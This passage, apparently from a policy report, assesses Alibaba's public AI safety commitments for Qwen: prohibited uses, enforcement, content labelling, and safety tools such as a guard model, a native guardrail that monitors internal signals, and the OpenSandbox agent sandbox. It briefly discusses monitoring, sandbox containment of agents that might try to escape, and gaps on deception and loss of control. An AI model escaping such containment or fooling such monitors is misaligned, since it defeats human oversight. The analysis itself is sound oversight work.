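Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a page on the group's English website, is its clearest public statement of how people may use Qwen. It was online in September 2026 and carries no date. The page repeats the six principles and then lists six categories of prohibited use:

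- harm to minors, including any sexual abuse material;
- privacy violations, such as surveillance or facial recognition without explicit consent;
- content that promotes violence, terrorism, hatred or self-harm;
- fraud, impersonation and disinformation;
- human trafficking and the exploitation of workers;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, unless the law permits it.

The last item is unexpectedly specific and closely follows the wording of a ban in the EU's AI Act, so Alibaba probably wrote at least part of the page with European law in mind.

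Alibaba does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons by name, though using Qwen to make a biological weapon would break the general rule against causing harm and probably the one on violence or terrorism. Alibaba says slightly more about cyberattacks. It forbids users to bypass security safeguards and, elsewhere on the page, to interfere with power grids, healthcare databases or voting machines.

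For high-risk situations, the page also requires a qualified person to check Qwen's output before anyone relies on it for a medical, legal or financial decision. It tells users not to use Qwen for official policing, predictive policing or surveillance without explicit permission. These rules partly fulfil the promise to explain a model's limits, since they tell users where not to trust the model alone. But they cover Qwen in general rather than individual models, and a small open model and a closed flagship surely have different weaknesses.

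Alibaba says it enforces the rules through automated checks, human review and user reports, and may suspend people who break them. The page says "the Qwen model" may investigate and take legal action, which is presumably a drafting mistake. Suspension affects only people who use Alibaba's own service, not those who run downloaded weights. An outsider could test whether a particular request gets through, but couldn't tell how often Alibaba acts on violations, because it gives no figures for investigations or suspensions.

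The prohibited uses and the advice on high-risk situations cover what users may do with a model that Alibaba has released. Neither sets a threshold of severe risk above which Alibaba should not release a model, and nor do the technology ethics pages of the ESG report.

Alibaba already uses thresholds in its cloud business. Alibaba's *Building digital platforms for enterprise customers* explains that when a measurement from a cloud product passes a preset limit, Alibaba Cloud issues an emergency notification, finds the cause and starts to restore service. Alibaba has not published a limit for dangerous AI capabilities, and one reason may be that they are much harder to measure than a server fault.

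On the same page, Alibaba presents Qwen3.6-Plus as strong at coding and Qwen3.7-Max as designed for agents, with better coding and reasoning. Describing the abilities of these recent models counts toward the pledge, although any company would advertise its product's strengths.

Alibaba says it explains the limitations of its AI services, and how to use them, in its service agreements and other public channels. It also labels AI-generated images, videos and other content, both visibly and with hidden data in the file. These labels are useful, but Chinese rules already require both kinds. Alibaba's 43 patents on labelling technology go beyond what the rules require, and it says one of its hidden watermarks survives cropping, compression and conversion to another format.

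In late November 2026, Alibaba's list of reports, *Ratings & Awards*, included its annual ESG reports, reports on using AI for good and several documents on carbon emissions and finance, but no frontier safety framework. This agrees with what outside researchers have found, and it is better evidence of a real gap than an omission from one web page would be. Alibaba could still have internal thresholds that it has never promised to publish.

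### Commitment 6: Safety research

Alibaba has released several research tools, which outsiders can check more easily than anything else it has disclosed. The most relevant deal with harmful output and agents.

One is YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, an openly released model that checks other models' inputs and outputs for safety risks. Unlike many guardrails, which only allow or block a message, it also explains which risk it found so that a person can review the decision. Operators can change its safety rules without retraining it. Alibaba says the model covers 25 languages and is among the top performers on several public safety benchmarks. The ESG report gives no scores, but anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and measure its performance.

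Alibaba has also developed what it calls a native guardrail, which monitors a model's internal signals as it writes an answer and is designed to stop harmful content before it appears. A conventional filter checks the answer only after it is written, by which time the user may already have seen something harmful.

Someone who downloads Qwen's open weights can leave out a guard model, so guard models are most useful to businesses that want their own products to be safe.

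Alibaba has released OpenSandbox, which runs AI agents in an isolated environment and limits their access to networks and computing resources. The project has a silver badge for good practice from OpenSSF, a software security foundation. Projects largely certify themselves for these badges, which cover how they manage their code, so the badge is weak evidence that the sandbox would contain an agent that tried to escape, though researchers can test that directly.

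The company has also built a Chinese dataset on technology ethics, with 11 dimensions and 36 labels, and says it is gradually using the data in training. It has published a guide to how AI models and applications should behave, including what to do when instructions conflict. Alibaba says the guide defines the limits of a model's behaviour, so it may be the closest thing the company has to a public safety baseline, and outsiders could check Qwen's answers against it. But a guide to good behaviour doesn't by itself set a limit on how often a model can break the rules and still be released.

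A related idea, which Alibaba calls constructive safety alignment, is to guide users who ask low-risk questions toward a safe answer instead of refusing. This could make a model more helpful without making it more dangerous, if the model can tell which questions are low-risk.

Alibaba does much of the remaining research with universities and state-backed laboratories. It works with Tsinghua University on the safety of agents and multimodal models, and has a joint AI safety laboratory with Zhejiang University. It drafts standards with Shanghai AI Laboratory, with which it also shares its experience of evaluating models and cleaning data.

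This is fairly good evidence for the sixth commitment. It covers agents, which the original pledge named, and Alibaba has shared several of the results. But the technology ethics pages don't cover embodied AI, and they include little about whether models might deceive people or resist human control. A sandbox is relevant to the pledge's "uncontrollable elements" because it limits the damage an agent can do, but it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to cause damage.

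Publishing these tools goes beyond the legal duties described above. Alibaba has commercial reasons to do this work, so the pledge may not have prompted it. Businesses are more likely to build on Qwen if they can control its output, and a free sandbox helps Alibaba sell them computing power for agents.

### The evidence and the gaps

| Commitment | Main evidence from Alibaba | Could an outsider check it? | Main gap |
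|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Teams, baselines and open releases | Ethics committee, six principles, three sets of group rules, review of open weights, national certification for Qwen | Partly: the certificate relates to an outside standard, but the rules and review decisions are internal | No named safety lead or explicit release baseline |
| 2. Testing | Statements by Qian Lei, a five-step process, S-Eval, a public security challenge | The S-Eval method, yes; whether Alibaba used it before a release, no | No pass rates or red-team findings in the ESG report's technology ethics pages |
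| 3. Data security | Encryption, access controls, backups, 11 privacy audits | Mostly by regulators and auditors | No specific account of how Alibaba detects data poisoning |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Penetration tests, nine drills, disconnection of data-centre buildings, SOC reports | Partly, especially by cloud customers | Little on incidents caused by a model itself |
| 5. Transparency | Prohibited uses, advice on high-risk decisions, labels on AI content | The published rules and labels, yes; enforcement, no | No known severe-risk thresholds and no enforcement figures |
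| 6. Safety research | YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, OpenSandbox, behaviour guide, work with universities | Yes, for the tools that Alibaba has released | Little on embodied AI, deception or loss of control |
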